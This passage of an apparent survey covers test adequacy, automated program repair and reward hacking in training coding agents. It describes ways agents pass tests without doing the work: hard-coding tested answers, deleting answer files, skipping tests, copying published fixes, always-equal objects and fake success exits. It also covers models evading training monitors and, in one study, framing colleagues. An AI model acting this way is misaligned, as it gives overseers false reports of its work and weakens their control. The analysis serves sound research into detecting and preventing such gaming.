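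Stricter coverage didn't help much. Modified condition coverage requires 2ⁿ test cases for a decision with n conditions, but it ranked the suites almost exactly as statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but should not be a target.

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues against controlling for the number of tests. Programmers write tests when they notice code that no test runs, rather than aiming for a set number, and this raises both the coverage and the number of tests. Holding the number fixed therefore hides part of the effect of aiming for coverage. Evanco made a similar objection about class size. The number is also somewhat arbitrary, since a programmer can put ten checks into one test or spread them over ten.

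Chen and colleagues add a statistical objection to studies of whether a suite detects one particular bug. For example, 23 of the 6,068 tests available for the Closure compiler detect a certain bug, so a suite made of a random tenth of the tests has a 91 per cent chance of detecting it. Because detection varies so little between suites of that size, the highest possible correlation with it is about 0.56 instead of 1. This ceiling doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, because they counted thousands of mutants, but the objection to fixing suite size still does.

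Chen and colleagues ran their own comparison on 231 real bugs. They built suites by adding a developer's test only if it increased coverage, and these were more likely to detect the bug than random suites of the same size. Until no remaining test could increase coverage, they also did at least as well as suites chosen to kill mutants. The best approach was to add tests that increased coverage until none were left, then add tests that killed more mutants. Coverage is thus a good guide to what to test next, even though high total coverage is weak evidence that the existing tests are good.

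### How Google uses them

*Code coverage at Google* (Ivankovic, Just and Fraser, 2019) reports that Google computes coverage for one billion lines of code a day and applies it to individual changes during review. On Google's testing blog, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) call 60 per cent coverage of a whole project "acceptable", 75 per cent "commendable" and 90 per cent "exemplary", but advise against imposing one figure on every team. For new code, they suggest covering at least 90 per cent of each commit.

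Drawing on experience, Arguelles and his co-authors are cautious about code coverage and call it an open question whether coverage alone reduces defects. Programmers may stop adding tests once they reach a coverage target, or copy and paste tests of little value to reach it. Low coverage guarantees that large parts of the product are untested, but high coverage guarantees only that the tests ran the code.

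Google uses mutants without setting a target mutation score. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company found a mutation score gave programmers nothing concrete to do. When someone submits a change for review, the system mutates only changed lines that tests already run, with at most one mutant per line, and shows some of the mutants that the tests failed to catch as review comments. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask for a test, and the programmer can click "Not useful".

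At first developers judged 15 per cent of the mutants productive. One kind of unproductive mutant changed the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16. A test could detect that, but it would also fail whenever someone changed the capacity for a good reason. Google used the developers' feedback to write more than a hundred rules for suppressing unproductive mutants, and the productive share rose to 89 per cent.

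Showing mutants in code review comments seems to lead programmers to test more. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, compared changes that received mutants with changes that received only coverage results. Between the start and end of review, the median change gained one edited block of test code if it had mutants and none if it had only coverage results. Programmers also edited more tests in files where they had seen mutants more often, a trend that did not appear with coverage. Projects chose whether to join, so teams that already cared about testing may account for some of the difference.

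Coverage can also prompt better tests if the display makes clear what to do. Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues (2024) report in *Productive Coverage* that a version of coverage designed to be easier to act on improved test quality without slowing down coding.

### Rewarding agents for their tests

Most of the evidence in favour of coverage comes from tests that programmers wrote to check their code. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* cites earlier evidence that tests written only to raise coverage tend to be poor at detecting faults. An agent rewarded for coverage has no reason to write any other kind. It can earn the full reward by calling every function in the codebase with a few inputs and ignoring the results.

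A reward for killing mutants is harder to earn with tests that check nothing, since they can kill only mutants that crash or never finish. But mutation testing assumes that the current program is correct. An agent could run each function on many inputs, record the outputs and write tests that require the same outputs. These tests would kill most mutants but also enforce existing bugs. If the discount function still rounded up, they would require the price to be 8.50.

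Models already make this mistake without any such reward. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 language models write tests for 318 Java methods, once from a buggy version and once from the corrected one. One buggy method compared two pieces of text and reported that "abc" differed from "abc" if Java stored them as different types. A model wrote a test requiring the wrong answer when it saw this code, and a test requiring the right answer when it saw the corrected code.

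With corrected code, coverage was useful for ranking models. The correlation between a model's average branch coverage and the share of real bugs its tests detected was 0.86, the same as for the mutation score, but the sample was only 13 model configurations. With buggy code, coverage correlated only weakly with detection. The mutation score was meaningless in this case because calculating it requires discarding any test that fails on the current program, including tests that expose the bug.

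Even with corrected code, the correlation between coverage and detection was typically below 0.2 among batches of tests written by the same model. This suggests that coverage may be a poor training reward, because reinforcement learning compares attempts by one model. The evidence is indirect, though, since the batches tested different methods, while training usually compares several attempts at the same task.

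A better reward uses two versions of the program, one with a known bug and one with the bug fixed. It pays only for a test that fails on the broken version and passes on the fixed one, which is also how Zhao and colleagues decided whether a test had detected a bug. For the rounding bug, the possible outcomes are:

| Test | Broken version | Fixed version | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | Passes | Passes | 0 |
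| Always fails | Fails | Fails | 0 |
| Requires 8.50 | Passes | Fails | 0 |
| Requires 8.49 | Fails | Passes | 1 |

An agent could still cheat if it wrote the fix as well as the test. It could add an unused function called `fixed` and test only whether that function existed. The fix should therefore come from someone else, and the agent shouldn't see it.

Current evidence suggests that the requirement for tests to pass on correct code is hard to meet. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to write new tests that would catch wrong patches that had passed a public benchmark's tests. Of these new tests, 61.9 per cent failed on the correct fix. Many of them could still have earned a reward based only on failing the wrong patch.

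Having a model judge the tests was not a good substitute for running them. Rajan ran 61 tests that a model judge had approved as blocking a wrong patch, and the judge was wrong on 30 of them. Even when the procedure had already discarded tests that failed on the correct fix, the judge was wrong on 16 of 42. Rajan also cites SWEPatchTest, which found that only 9.21 per cent of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

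The reward is still usable at these rates, because training can build on occasional successes. Rajan eventually obtained valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one coding agent's training data by running each test to check it. Rajan also mentions several reinforcement learning systems that work on single functions and check model-written tests against reference solutions. Another project Rajan mentions, Arctic-SWE, strengthened the tests in three collections of training tasks and reported better results from training.

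The main difficulty is finding enough bugs with trustworthy fixes. Mutants are easier to produce, since a company can plant a fault in a program it trusts and reward tests that pass on the original and fail on the mutant. But an agent trained only on mutants would get little practice with faults that no mutant resembles, such as a wrong choice of algorithm. Such faults made up 17 per cent of Just's sample.

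## Automated program repair, 2009 to 2019: search rewarded by passing tests

Years before language models could write useful code, researchers built programs that searched for bug fixes and scored each candidate fix with the project's own tests. This research, called automated program repair, is the first well-documented case of a machine optimising directly against a test suite. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced GenProg, the best-known early tool, in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009).

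### How GenProg searched

GenProg needs a program's source code, some tests that the program passes and at least one that it fails because of the bug. The version that Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues describe in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012) works like this:

1. It records which statements each test runs. A statement that only failing tests run gets a weight of 1, one that passing tests also run gets 0.1, and one that no test runs gets 0.
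2. It creates a few dozen random patches. For each edit it picks a statement, favouring high weights, and either deletes it, inserts a copy of another statement before it or replaces it with such a copy. The copies come from elsewhere in the same program, so GenProg never writes a new statement.
3. It applies each patch and runs the failing tests and a random sample of the others. The score is the number of tests passed, with the originally failing tests counting double.
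4. It keeps mostly high-scoring patches, mixes their edits in pairs and mutates the results.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a patch passes every test or time runs out.

Le Goues and her co-authors tested GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source C programs, which together have 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. GenProg found patches for 55 of the bugs. The computing for all 105 attempts cost $403, or $7.32 per repaired bug, and a successful repair took 96 minutes on average.

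### Plausible and correct patches

The figure of 55 includes every bug for which the test run accepted a patch. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied the published patches from GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE, recompiled the programs and checked whether their outputs were right. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if the patch fixes the bug.

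| Tool | Patches checked | Plausible | Plausible, but only delete functionality | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed 2 of the 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues wrote a test exposing the fault in each plausible patch they judged wrong, so the result doesn't depend on their opinion of the patches. By their count, 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did, which a tool would have had to guess from the tests. Even without those, GenProg fixed at most 2 of 69.

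Nearly three quarters of the GenProg patches failed the tests they had supposedly passed, because many of the checks were too weak. In libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, not that the image was right. The script that tested PHP, a programming language, was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched copy. If the patch made PHP crash, GenProg could record a pass. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible.

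Most of the plausible patches only removed functionality. Often the only test of a feature was the one that exposed its bug, so deleting the feature also removed the failure. Suppose the online shop wrongly rejects a discount code on its last valid day, and no other test involves expiry dates. Deleting the expiry check makes every test pass, but customers can then use expired codes. Similarly, a safety check in libtiff sometimes rejected valid input. The patches removed the check, which reopened a vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code on the user's machine.

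Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It can delete a statement, make a function return early or force an `if` to always take the same branch. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3. AE had the same totals, and GenProg had 18 and 2. Kali considered fewer than 1,700 patches for each bug, while the older tools had tens of thousands to search.

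Kali can't write a fix that needs new logic. If it does at least as well as GenProg on a benchmark, then a good score on that benchmark is no evidence that a tool can write such fixes. Running a deliberately crude competitor is therefore an easy way to check a grader's validity. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, had already suggested similar checks in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. He advised checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a given test.

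A later experiment on Java programs, *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), also found that most patches were wrong. Of 84 patches, 11 were correct, 61 were incorrect, and the rest were unclear. The Java version of GenProg produced five of the correct patches, while the Java version of Kali produced only one. These numbers are small, but they suggest that Kali's lead over GenProg on the C bugs was partly due to the choice of benchmark.

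### Why better tests did not produce better patches

Qi and colleagues also repaired the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests to catch those, it produced none.

The better tests eliminated the wrong patches, but GenProg could seldom generate correct ones. SPR, a later tool by two of the same researchers, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs. GenProg could have generated only three of those patches. GenProg also had little to guide its search, because most of the bugs had a single failing test, so a nearly correct patch usually scored no better than the unpatched program.

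Weimer says that the quality of a repair is the lower of the technique's quality and the test suite's. In one of his own examples, the test suite was the limit. A small web server with five tests had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. GenProg fixed the hole by removing support for POST requests altogether. With a sixth test, it found a high-quality repair.

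Even a tool that can generate the correct patch may not return it. According to *ARJA* (2017), an analysis of these tools' candidate patches found that correct patches were rare and plausible ones relatively common. If 50 patches pass the tests and only one is correct, a search that stops at the first passing patch will usually return a wrong one.

### Measuring overfitting with held-out tests

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used held-out tests to measure overfitting on a larger scale. A patch overfits if it passes the tests the tool could see but fails others that check the same requirements.

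They collected 998 buggy programs from students in an introductory C course. The programs were attempts at six assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each assignment had two test suites of 6 to 10 tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements. The other came mostly from KLEE, a program that generates tests automatically, and covered every branch of a model solution.

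In the main experiment, the researchers made the instructor's tests visible to GenProg and RSRepair and graded the patches with the generated tests. They ran each tool on 778 of the buggy programs with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the visible tests, and made 20 attempts at each combination, for a total of 62,240 runs per tool. GenProg found a patch that passed all the visible tests in 26 per cent of its runs, and RSRepair in 31 per cent. The median patch from each tool passed only 75 per cent of the generated tests.

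A patch that fails a quarter of the held-out tests is still wrong, even if this result sounds better than Qi's. The tools did worst on programs that already passed most of their tests, as most real software needing repair would. On those programs, they were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

The students overfitted too. While working, they could submit their programs to learn how many of the instructor's tests passed, but they could not see the tests. Their final versions often failed some of the generated tests, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. Professional programmers might have done better, and so might the students if their grades had not depended on the number of tests passed.

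Patches improved when the tools saw more of the instructor's tests, but the source of the tests mattered more. Smith and colleagues also swapped the suites, so that GenProg and RSRepair built patches against the generated tests. These patches did much worse on the instructor's tests, which showed that full branch coverage had not made the generated suite safe to optimise against.

One student's median function failed when the first number was larger than the second and the third was the median. GenProg changed it to return the third number in nearly every case where the first was larger than the second. Only one of the six generated tests visible to GenProg had a first number larger than the second. Its input was 2, 0 and 1, where the third number is the median, so the patched function passed all six tests. But it returned 8 instead of 6 for the input 6, 2 and 8, and it passed five of the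 instructor's seven tests, one fewer than before the repair. Another run produced a patch that returned the third number only after ruling out the other two, which is correct for any input. Both patches passed all the visible tests, so which one a user got depended on chance.

Smith and colleagues tried two remedies without much success. They trimmed unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches, which made no difference. They also combined several of its patches for the same bug into one program that returned the patches' most common answer, but this made no difference either because the patches were too similar.

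Because the programs had only about 20 lines and a handful of tests, the exact percentages may not apply to large projects. But overfitting also occurs without random search. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) found it in tools that derive a patch by solving logical constraints. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) found it in patches by language models, including one by Claude that avoided the call that had crashed but didn't copy the object as the developers intended. In that study, 16.38 per cent of the faulty repairs passed the tests.

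### The case for relying on tests

Most projects have only tests to judge a repair by. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, but the pace and scale of software development often rule it out for all but the most safety-critical systems, according to *Automated Program Repair* (2019), a review of the field. GenProg's creators have acknowledged a drawback of relying on tests. In *Trusted Software Repair for System Resiliency* (2016), Weimer, Forrest and colleagues write that the repair techniques that scale best can be the hardest to trust.

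In their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring a patch to match the developer's own fix is too strict. For example, GenProg stopped an attack on the directory server openldap by removing a faulty loop. This removal limited request tags to values up to 127, while the developers' fix kept the larger values. But openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

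Another GenProg patch closed a security hole in PHP but also stopped PHP from replacing single characters in text. When the researchers replayed 12,000 past requests to a web server, the share of responses that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Deleting a rarely used feature may well be a good emergency measure when nobody is available to write a proper fix. But replaying ordinary traffic can't show whether a patch is safe. For example, the libtiff check protected users from malicious images, so users wouldn't have noticed its removal until someone attacked them.

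A wrong patch also does less harm as a suggestion than as an automatic change. The retrospective cites a 2024 study in which correct suggestions greatly improved programmers' odds of fixing a bug. Overfitted suggestions lowered those odds, but by less than correct ones raised them.

### Extra checks and human approval

Some researchers tried to filter out bad patches by generating more tests. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) describes DiffTGen, which looks for inputs on which the original and patched programs behave differently and uses them to test the patch. This helps find features that a patch has broken, but a difference in behavior alone doesn't show which program is right. *ARJA* mentions another study in which generated tests did little to help tools produce correct patches.

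Other tools used information besides the tests. Prophet, by the same two researchers as SPR, learned from past changes to open-source projects what successful human patches look like and first tried the candidate patches that most resembled them. Qi and colleagues report that it correctly fixed 14 of the 105 bugs, compared with GenProg's 2.

By 2018, Facebook was using a repair tool called SapFix on its Android app. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* explains that Sapienz, an automated testing tool, finds a crash and helps to locate the faulty code. SapFix may then undo the change that caused the crash, apply a template from earlier human fixes or try small random edits. It checks that the patched code compiles, that the crash is gone and that no new crashes appear. SapFix can't deploy a patch without an engineer's approval.

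The engineer's approval matters because a patch can stop a crash by deleting the feature that crashes. Facebook says that engineers accepted some of the patches but gives no acceptance rate, so it is hard to tell how much work the tool saved. Reviewers may also miss wrong patches. Qi and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which people found GenProg's patches as easy to maintain as human ones. The patches were wrong, but the study gave no indication that any participant had noticed.

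### Overfitting and tampering

A patch that overfits gives wrong answers on untested inputs but doesn't change the grader. Tampering means changing the grader or something it depends on. Weimer gives examples of both, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, retells them.

MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. This was overfitting, and more tests led to a better repair. In another experiment, the tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers. One of GenProg's variants passed by deleting the answer file and producing no output. Adding more answers to the file wouldn't have helped, since the program could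 have deleted those too. The program should not have had access to the answer file, just as the PHP test script should have run on an unpatched copy of PHP.

GenProg made random edits and kept the ones that scored well, without using any information about how its graders worked. Tampering with them therefore required only write access and enough attempts. A coding agent can read the test files and work out which edit would make them pass, instead of having to find it by luck.

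## Passing tests as the reward in training coding agents

GenProg started each repair from scratch, so a trick that fooled one project's tests did not affect the next repair. Companies that train coding agents also reward attempts that pass tests, but training makes a trick that earned a reward in one project more likely in later ones, including customers' projects.

### From a merged pull request to a training task

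Training takes thousands of tasks that a computer can grade, and old pull requests are an easy source of them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, describes how to turn pull requests into tasks. A program picks a merged pull request that refers to an issue, which is a report of a bug or missing feature, and separates the fix from the tests. It then restores the repository to its state before the fix and puts this old code in a container, an isolated environment with everything the project needs to run. The agent receives the old code and a description of the problem. When it finishes, a script adds the tests from the pull request and runs them. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

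A task is usable only if its tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026), a report on training the model family of that name, also uses tests that pass both before and after the fix. If the shop's rounding bug became a task, the test requiring 8.49 would be a fail-to-pass test. The tests of full-price purchases would be pass-to-pass tests, which fail if the agent breaks something else while fixing discounts. Xiaomi requires the same results in eight runs. This removes the worst flaky tests, although a test that fails a tenth of the time still has a 43 per cent chance of passing all eight.

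When an issue describes the problem too briefly to work from, Xiaomi has a model write a fuller description from the fix and instructs it not to reveal how the fix works.

### How one update rewards a cheat

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the rounding bug. Two repair the function, one passes only by special-casing the tested price and discount, and five fail. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484.

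Each attempt then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- pass: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29
- failure: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

Training makes an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. The cheating attempt has an advantage of +1.29, the same as each honest repair.

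The push also depends on how the other attempts did:

| Group of eight attempts | Honest pass | Cheat | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest passes, one undetected cheat | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| No honest passes, one undetected cheat | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Two honest passes, grader gives the cheat 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

A cheat is reinforced about twice as strongly when no honest attempt succeeds, so tasks that are too hard for the model are the most likely to teach it to cheat. Consistent with this, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that including easier coding problems in training can reduce reward hacking. Xiaomi subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which shrinks the gap: a lone cheat gets +0.875 instead of +0.625, or 1.4 times as much. Xiaomi also discards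 groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, since all their advantages are zero.

### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

*The Verification Horizon* judges a reward by three properties. Scalability is whether a company can produce the signal cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness, another name for validity, is how much of the user's intention the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the signal stays faithful on unusual inputs and as the model gets better at earning the reward.

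The Qwen Team considers tests to be scalable and fairly robust but able to check only a small part of what users want. Language models used as judges are scalable and faithful, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them to grade a training run. The team also experimented with rubrics, automated browsing and user feedback, mostly for work that tests measure poorly.

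The team concludes that no fixed grader will last and that companies must keep rebuilding them as models improve. It cites Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. The theorem rules out a universal grader but not a complete one for a particular job, such as one that compares all ten million combinations of price and percentage in the shop. Most repository tasks have no such comparison, and their tests can accept incorrect code or reject correct code.

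### Tests that do not match the task

Programmers write a pull request's tests to check their own fix, not to grade other people's solutions. The Qwen Team found one task described only as "do-while loop", but its tests also required an unrelated operator. The requirements for another task were in a private Slack channel. In a third, the description was about a failing import but the tests checked plasma physics, so fixing the import didn't affect the result. One set of tests passed only if a message contained the original programmer's typo.

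To filter out such tasks, the team built an agent that explores the repository and checks the description against the tests. When the agent could also see the original fix, its verdicts on whether tests matched descriptions had a precision of 76 per cent and a recall of 87 per cent against human labels, so the filter itself makes many mistakes. Bad tasks were much more common among those an earlier model had never solved, so some of the apparent difficulty of those tasks came from bad grading. Training on the filtered tasks still improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same.

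An audit by Rajan measured the opposite error, which is tests passing wrong work. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of bugs from Python projects. The first version of the audit, in June 2026, reported that such a patch passed in 14 of the tasks, or 28.6 per cent. The corrected figure is 22.4 per cent, because in three of those 14 tasks only the real fix had passed. One wrong patch checked which functions had called it and changed its behaviour only inside two of the tests.

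A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8 per cent of the tasks on average, so the rate depends on the attacking model as well as the tests. Both models were shown the first 30 lines of the real fix to help them avoid it. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0 per cent, which is a better guide to what an agent in training might find.

These were deliberate attacks, and an agent that is trying to fix the bug may rarely write such a patch. Rajan therefore also examined released training data. One open coding agent was trained to imitate 5,016 attempts that had passed their tests. This method is simpler than GRPO, but what the model learns still depends on the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches alongside the correct fixes, and 19.4 per cent produced a different result in a case that the issue described. Most of the differences were harmless or unclear. A model that reviewed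 them labelled 6.9 per cent of the 873 patches as wrong fixes. The figure ranges from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent depending on how two model reviews are combined, and no person checked the labels.

One of the wrong patches checked for the random numbers used in the tests and returned the answers from a hard-coded table. Another removed security checks from a login service. Two other public training sets had lower rates of wrong fixes, 5.4 and 2.3 per cent.

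Rajan makes no claim about how much this harms training, but cites an experiment by Zhang (2026). *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training with and without naturally occurring false positives on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and found a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. A few accidental gaps in the tests may do little harm when tasks are short. Agents working in a full repository have more ways to cheat, some of which don't involve a wrong patch.

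### Ways to pass without doing the work

The Qwen Team used an automated reviewer to look for seven suspicious behaviours in its model's training attempts. The team had already deleted later commits, which could contain the fix, from the projects' histories and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it. Overall, 60.0 per cent of attempts passed their tests.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed |
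|---|---|---|
| Writing code specially for visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing edits by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing how the tests run, for example by skipping some | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Searching online for information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Downloading or copying the published fix | 4.3% | 72.3% |
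| Changing the tests or their expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The team infers that its precautions had stopped most of these behaviours from helping the agent pass, with copying the published fix as the main exception. That may be right, but if the agent tampers with tests mainly when it is stuck on a hard task, those attempts will have a low pass rate even if tampering helps. The labels also cover some innocent behaviour. In the team's example of changing the tests, the agent added a new test file to reproduce a bug, as careful programmers routinely do. The team treats this as a risk because the file might affect the grading if it stayed in the repository.

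Copying a published fix is a form of cheating in training, even though the resulting code is usually correct, because training is meant to teach the model to repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet. In ordinary programming, copying a fix from a newer version of a library saves everyone time. Better tests can't catch the copying, because a copied patch may be identical to one written independently, so the grader has to examine how the agent produced the patch.

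### Qwen's behaviour monitor

The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including its commands, network requests and opened files. It checks for patterns such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the merged fix. When it finds one, the training algorithm penalises the attempt. Periodically, a reviewing agent examines a sample of attempts, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any new tricks that recur to the monitor's list of patterns.

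The team compared a model trained this way with one trained without the monitor. It called a pass "clean" if the attempt had not triggered the monitor and "hacked" if it had. Adding the two gives the score that the tests alone would have reported:

| Benchmark | Training | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Without monitor | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.84% |
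| | With monitor | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Without monitor | 50.73% | 23.76% | 74.49% |
| | With monitor | 66.33% | 0.84% | 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Without monitor | 33.43% | 20.61% | 54.04% |
| | With monitor | 50.27% | 0.13% | 50.40% |

With monitoring, the raw score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 77.8 to 65.7 per cent, while clean passes rose by 28.5 percentage points. The other two benchmarks show the same pattern, so a company that looked only at test results would have picked the unmonitored model on all three.

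In the unmonitored run, clean passes fell sharply late in training, while the raw pass rate could remain high. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found a similar trend in agents that were not being trained but repeatedly revised a program to raise its score on a set of public tasks. The share of optimisations that improved the public score without improving results on held-out tasks rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100.

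The weak point in Qwen's comparison is that it uses the training monitor to determine which passes count as clean. The clean score would also rise if the model learned to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting their systematic flaws. Monitors that gave the model more to learn from were better at suppressing reward hacking, but models also evaded them more often.

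Still, undetected cheating would have to be very common to explain the whole result. Honest passes on SWE-bench Verified would have failed to rise only if at least 28.5 of the 65.0 points, or 44 per cent of the passes counted as clean, were undetected cheats. The reviewing agent looked for new tricks throughout training and would probably have noticed some of them at that rate. On SWE-bench Multilingual, undetected cheats would need to make up only 24 per cent of the passes counted as clean.

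A more likely problem is cheating that the monitor was not designed to detect. The patterns the team describes all concern looking up a fix, so a patch written just to pass the visible tests might match none of them and be counted as clean.

The rise in clean passes also reflects conduct more than skill. Every hacked pass counts as a failure, even if the unmonitored model could have fixed the bug honestly. On SWE-bench Verified, the unmonitored model triggered the monitor in 51.5 per cent of its attempts. Among the rest, 75 per cent passed, compared with 66 per cent for the monitored model. This doesn't show that the unmonitored model was better at fixing bugs, because it may have worked honestly mainly on the easier tasks. But its clean score of 36.5 per cent probably understates how many bugs it could have fixed honestly.

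A separate grader not used in training would give a more convincing answer. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded models according to a leaky grader and used a stricter one only to audit the results, so the models were not rewarded for fooling the stricter grader.

### Removing the answers before training

Xiaomi put more effort into making cheating impossible. Its models had found several ways to get published fixes. In one attempt to repair pytest, a Python testing tool, a model installed a newer version of pytest and read the corrected code. In an attempt to repair the plotting library Matplotlib, a model downloaded the latest version.

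Xiaomi blocked network access to such fixes and deleted later commits, leftover patches, build logs and compiled files that might contain the solution. A separate "hack agent" then tried to exploit the prepared tasks and found many routes that Xiaomi had not seen in training. Xiaomi repeatedly cleaned the tasks and reran the agent until it could not exploit any of them.

During training, a grading agent also compared attempts at the same task and gave confirmed cheats a reward of zero. These stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout the run, which is at most about 500 of the 25,000 or so attempts in each update (1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each). The figure doesn't include cheats that the system missed, which could still teach the model to cheat.

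Xiaomi also found that rewarding only test results worsened even code that didn't appear to cheat. Models increasingly added code for compatibility problems that might not exist, hid errors and loosened the checks on input. These changes could help the code pass, but they made it harder to maintain. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this result when an employer rewards only one part of a job.

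Xiaomi's remedy keeps the tests but gives better solutions a larger share of the reward. For most coding tasks, the grading agent ranks the passing attempts in a group and assigns each a quality factor f between 0 and 1. If A is the original advantage of a passing attempt, the new one is

A′ = λ · f · A, where λ = (sum of A) / (sum of f · A)

and both sums run over the passing attempts. In the shop example, with the cheat reduced to zero and no division by the standard deviation, the two honest repairs have advantages of 0.75 each. If the grader gives the tidy repair a factor of 1 and the clumsy one 0.5, then λ = 1.5 / 1.125 ≈ 1.33. The tidy repair gets 1.00 and the clumsy one 0.50, which still add up to 1.5. (Xiaomi caps λ so that it can't become very large.)

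In a comparison on coding tasks, models trained with this grading tended to write smaller patches that kept to the request. Their pass rate also kept improving, while models trained without it made such long attempts that more hit the length limit. The quality factor adds nothing to failed attempts, so elegant code that doesn't work earns no reward.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

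Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites work published in March 2025 by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which such models, trained on coding tasks, wrote in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. Penalising such statements during training can teach a model to hide its intention and keep cheating.

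In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined whether cheating on coding tasks affects a model's behavior elsewhere. They told a model about possible cheats, either in its instructions or through extra training on invented documents, and then trained it on coding tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, including some that checked whether a model would disrupt a system that monitored it or frame a colleague.

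The Anthropic team also tried telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, which reduced the spread. A plausible reason is that a model with permission to cheat isn't disobeying anyone, so training strengthens cheating without strengthening disobedience.

Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly, because they have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated it at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. Their tasks permitted three cheats:

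- returning an object that claims to be equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds
- ending the program early with a code that means success
- adding a configuration file that changes how the testing tool reports results

When the instructions described these cheats but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. Other misconduct increased much less consistently. One of the worst models framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials, but its rates on three other evaluations were between 2.5 and 5.5 per cent. Its average was 12.8 per cent, nearly all of it from the framing evaluation. A control model, trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled, also became slightly more prone to misconduct.

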